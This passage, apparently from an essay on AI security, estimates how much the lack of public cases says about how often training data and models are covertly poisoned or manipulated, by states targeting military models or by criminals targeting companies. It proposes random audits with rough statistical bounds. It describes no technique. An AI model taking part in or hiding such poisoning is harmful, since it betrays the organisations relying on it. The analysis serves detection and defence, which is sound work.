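If the guesses below are about right, the lack of public cases is good evidence against hundreds of manipulations but not against a handful. Suppose victims notice one manipulation in five and publish one in four of those they notice. Each manipulation then has a 5% chance of becoming public. If there had been 100 independent cases, the chance that none became public would be only 0.6%. With ten cases, it would be 60%.

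A state that poisons a military model is probably much less likely to be discovered. The victim would also have strong reasons to keep any discovery secret, so the lack of public cases is weak evidence that states aren't doing this. It is better evidence that criminals aren't doing it to ordinary companies, although few companies may be checking for this kind of change.

Auditors could test the two explanations by examining randomly chosen companies instead of waiting for suspected break-ins. If they checked the training data and models of 200 companies and found no manipulation, the share of all companies affected would probably be below about 1.5%, assuming audits always catch it. If audits caught it only half the time, the limit would be about 3%.
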